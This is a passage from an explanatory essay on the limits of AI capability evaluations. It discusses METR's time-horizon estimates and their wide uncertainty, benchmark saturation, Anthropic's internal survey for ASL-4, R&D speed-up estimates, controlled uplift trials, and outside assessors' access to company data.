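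A failure puts an upper bound on a model's ability only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. Astra's Standard score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, probably understated its ability. The failure must also be relevant to the danger being assessed. Astra failed on nearly all the Erdős conjectures in Epoch AI's set, but a model that can't prove them can still be a capable hacker. Testers may therefore run out of problems that are useful for safety decisions while plenty of hard problems remain in mathematics.

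### METR's task suite

METR's time horizons show how an upper bound disappears. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the calculation. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model has a time horizon of *h* hours, the model's chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. This is the item response curve from earlier, with difficulty measured by the logarithm of the task's length. The task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), so if β is 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

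According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite METR introduced in January had 228 tasks, 31 of which took eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. To see why this matters, suppose all 31 took exactly eight hours and β was 1.

| Model's time horizon | Chance of success on each task | Expected successes out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
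| 12 hours | 60% | 18.6 |
| 24 hours | 75% | 23.3 |
| 48 hours | 86% | 26.6 |
| 96 hours | 92% | 28.6 |

A rise from 12 to 24 hours adds almost five successes, but a rise from 48 to 96 adds only two, a difference that could easily be luck. The suite would show that both of the stronger models were well past eight hours, but not how far past.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The upper end is more than five times the estimate because the model failed too few long tasks for METR to estimate it precisely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that one task more or less might have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to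 8 or 20.

| How the horizon of Opus 4.6 is calculated | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 hours |
| A different set of tasks, WeirdML | 37.7 hours |

In the third result, the 50% horizon gets shorter even though the model makes fewer mistakes. The real Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, which makes the curve flatter, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Without the easy failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% sooner, but the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

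The private-task result suggests a leak, but METR found that nearly all of the difference came from a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on those tasks, and the model was good at similar tasks elsewhere. The last figure comes from *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's idea to the machine-learning puzzles described earlier. A time horizon therefore always applies to a particular collection of tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of curve.

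In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. The estimate is less certain than "at least" suggests, since the interval starts at about half of 16 hours.

Researchers can always extend a curve beyond their data, but they then have to assume where the model would fail. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the usual curve no longer fitted well. To get a rough estimate, the researchers added ten fake benchmarks with longer tasks. Any limit they estimate this way depends partly on what they assumed about those tasks.

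METR's November suite should help for a while, but Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of one working week would grow to four in just over seven months. Testers would then need tasks that take people a month or more, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to provide a human baseline.

In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, forecast that this would soon be a general problem. If progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The doubling time makes this plausible for tasks that a program can mark. The forecast may be too pessimistic about tasks that require judgement, where the models METR tested still did badly in November. But poor results on those tasks can rule out only dangers that depend on the same kind of judgement.

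METR has also proposed a measure with no top score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, the person achieves more for the money, so the figure gives an upper bound even if the model never fails outright. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The idea is promising, but the results cover a single task, the human cost is very uncertain, and the models were older than Astra.

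### Sixteen researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy has levels with increasingly strict safeguards. The company had used automated tests to rule out the level called ASL-4 for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so they could no longer rule out ASL-4. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. They said no, and Anthropic didn't place the model at ASL-4.

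Anthropic's later reports rely more on how fast its models are improving. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company's threshold is the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card.

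This approach doesn't require anyone to find a task that the model fails. But it measures the effect of AI on a whole company, which also depends on staff, computing power and new ideas. The warning also comes late, since the models have to speed up the research before anyone can measure the speedup.

### Controlled studies of how much a model helps

Researchers can measure a model's effect more directly by comparing people's work with and without it. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises a trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. The developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

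No benchmark score would have revealed that, and a model's effect on people is often what matters for safety. If novices with AI are no better at a dangerous laboratory procedure than novices without it, that is reassuring evidence about the model. But the study has to be large, because a small one could easily miss a real danger. If 10% of people succeed without AI, a study needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%.

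The delay is just as serious. A study of AI and biological weapons took months to complete, and METR's trial used models from the first half of 2025, so its result is weak evidence about current ones. METR has since found its method less reliable and has considered surveys and observational data instead. One reason is probably that people willing to work without AI are hard to find. Few researchers at OpenAI would volunteer for a control group, for example. When the company asked them what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

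Even a large and quick study gives a limited upper bound. It shows how much the model helped the participants, given the tools and practice they had. Experts might get more out of the model, and so might the same participants after another month with it.

### Expert judgement

Surveys such as Anthropic's cost little, can be finished in days, and can cover work that no program can grade. The 16 researchers knew both the job and the model, which makes them better judges than most outsiders. Independent forecasters have less at stake in the answer, but they may know little about a model that the company hasn't released.

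The main weakness of self-reports, as METR's trial shows, is that people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work even after doing it. The economists and machine-learning experts METR asked were also wrong, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model have since rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence.

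In both cases people seem to have overestimated AI. If that is typical, 16 researchers who say a model can't do a colleague's job may be more believable than 16 who say it can. But these researchers work for a company that would have faced stricter requirements if they had said the model could do the job. Anonymous answers, outside judges and a later check against what happened would each make such a survey more credible, but also slower.

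### Outside assessors with inside access

An outside group can examine evidence that a company doesn't publish. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It interviewed staff and saw test results for unreleased models, as well as data on training. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

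METR could also check Anthropic's own account. In August, Anthropic had reported that its models had not yet reached the threshold of two years' progress in one year. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version of that report understated the acceleration. An outsider who had only benchmark scores for released models could hardly have known this.

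Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks, or 44 person-weeks in total, on one question about one company. Anthropic kept training models in the meantime. Of the three unreleased models that METR considered, one finished training in July and the other two between August and October, so the findings from a single visit can be out of date soon after the assessors leave.

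The main weakness is that the company controls what everyone else sees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

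METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and they can withdraw both. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, which should reduce the delay but would still leave METR dependent on the company's goodwill. A legal right of access, with rules about what a company may redact, would address that dependence more directly.

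Outside assessors also need good benchmarks. METR's most precise published estimate, 1.9 times with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The interval includes the threshold of 2, so this estimate can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. If the underlying tests no longer distinguish between new models, the index will become less accurate, and assessors will have to rely more on interviews and their own judgement.
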